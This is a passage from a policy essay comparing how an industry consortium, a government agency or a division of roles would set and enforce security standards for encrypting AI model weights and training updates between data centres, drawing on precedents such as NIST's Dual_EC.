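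Nguyen and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to have a small group of intelligence officials inform the design of tests without writing them, and to agree beforehand which findings are public, which go only to the company and which stay secret. For a weights standard, the officials could tell the drafters to assume that an attacker controls one equipment supplier, without revealing how they know. If the warning is wrong, companies waste some money but the weights are no less safe. The officials should have to give public reasons for any advice that a protection is unnecessary, or that everyone must use a particular algorithm, because such advice could leave the weights exposed if it is mistaken or dishonest.

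### Dividing up the drafting

Many of these arguments apply to only some of the tasks involved in setting and enforcing standards. Mitch and colleagues' industry consortium would write the requirements, approve the auditors and decide who passes. In their binding option, the government's AI centre would set the rules, check compliance and punish violations. A law could instead give each task to whoever has the relevant knowledge and the least to gain from doing it badly.

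The threat model depends on what attackers can do and how much harm society will accept. Intelligence officials and outside researchers know about the attackers, and the people who would suffer the harm should have a say in how much is acceptable. Company engineers are better qualified to write the controls, because they know how the equipment behaves under load.

The body that approves the standards needs the power to reject a draft and enough technical staff to use that power well. It should also decide on exemptions, because otherwise the companies will do so once the other parties are no longer involved. Testers need access to the real system and a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

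Whoever can start revising a standard controls how long a known flaw stays in it. NIST kept Dual_EC for six years after researchers showed publicly how its back door could work, partly because only NIST could start a revision. Letting outsiders force a review would have helped, although reviewers would need a way to limit trivial complaints, such as requiring a working demonstration of an attack or of a weakness that would permit one.

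### One rule under three arrangements

A rule on encrypting weights between data centres illustrates how these choices affect a standard. A developer sending two terabytes of weights to another city over a rented 100-gigabit-per-second cable would need 160 seconds. Even if encryption halved the speed, the copy would take less than three minutes longer, which is unlikely to matter to the developer.

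Training one model in both cities at once is much harder. If the sites exchanged updates as large as the weights every ten seconds, each would have to send 1.6 terabits per second. If each encryption device handled 100 gigabits per second, each site would need 16 of them, or 32 for two layers of encryption. The updates also need protection, because someone with an old copy of the weights who records the later updates may be able to work out the finished model.

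| Decision | Industry consortium | Government agency | Divided roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threat model | Member companies | The agency, with intelligence advice | Independent panel, including a few members with security clearance |
| Write the controls | Member companies' engineers | Agency staff | Company engineers |
| Approve the text and exemptions | The consortium | The agency | A public agency, which can send drafts back |
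| Test the system | An auditor that the company hires | An NSA or CISA team | A team that the agency assigns |
| Reopen the text | The consortium | The agency | The agency, or anyone with a working attack |

The outcomes below are predictions from how similar bodies have behaved.

The consortium would probably finish its standard first. Its engineers would remember to cover training updates and know what the available devices can do. Its threat model might cover criminals who tap the cable but leave out a corrupt supplier, since guarding against one would mean buying a second layer of devices. The standard might also exempt cables a company owns or, like the power industry's rule for control centres, require only a plan.

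The government agency would be more likely to require two layers from different makers, especially if it had secret evidence against one of the makers. But its staff might write the rule with the 160-second copy in mind and learn only during the public comment period that it also requires 32 devices at each end of a training link. If they didn't change the rule, companies would ask for exemptions or move the whole training run to one site, which would make that site a more valuable target.

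If the roles were divided, the independent panel would first publish its assumptions, for example that an attacker can record everything on the cable, keep it for decades and control one supplier. The company engineers would then have to propose controls that stop this attacker. If they said two layers were too slow for training, the agency could ask its testers to measure the delay. It might then grant an 18-month exemption, with a published reason, that allows a single layer for training updates but still requires two for complete copies of the weights.

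The arrangements would also differ in how they handle flaws discovered later. Suppose a university team shows that a popular encryption device leaks its key. The consortium's members might own hundreds of these devices and give themselves a long deadline to replace them, as the payment card council did with old versions of TLS. A government agency might act at once, but it might also have known about the flaw for years and said nothing because its own spies were using it abroad. With divided roles, the university's demonstration would start a review, and the agency would have to publish a decision within, say, 90 days.

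When the work is divided, each extra body can cause delay or blame the others. The power industry's rule for control centres was slow even with only two bodies involved. The agency could reduce this risk by immediately requiring a single layer of encryption, which nobody is likely to oppose, while the other bodies debate the second layer.

If the cable carried users' prompts instead of weights, the same devices would work, but different people should help write the threat model. A user may worry about the developer's own staff, or about a government with a court order, as much as about a thief. Business customers, patients' groups and privacy researchers could describe those worries better than an intelligence official. Company engineers would still know best where prompts travel. Testers could send dummy prompts through the network and check that no machine keeps a readable copy longer than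 it needs to produce the answer.
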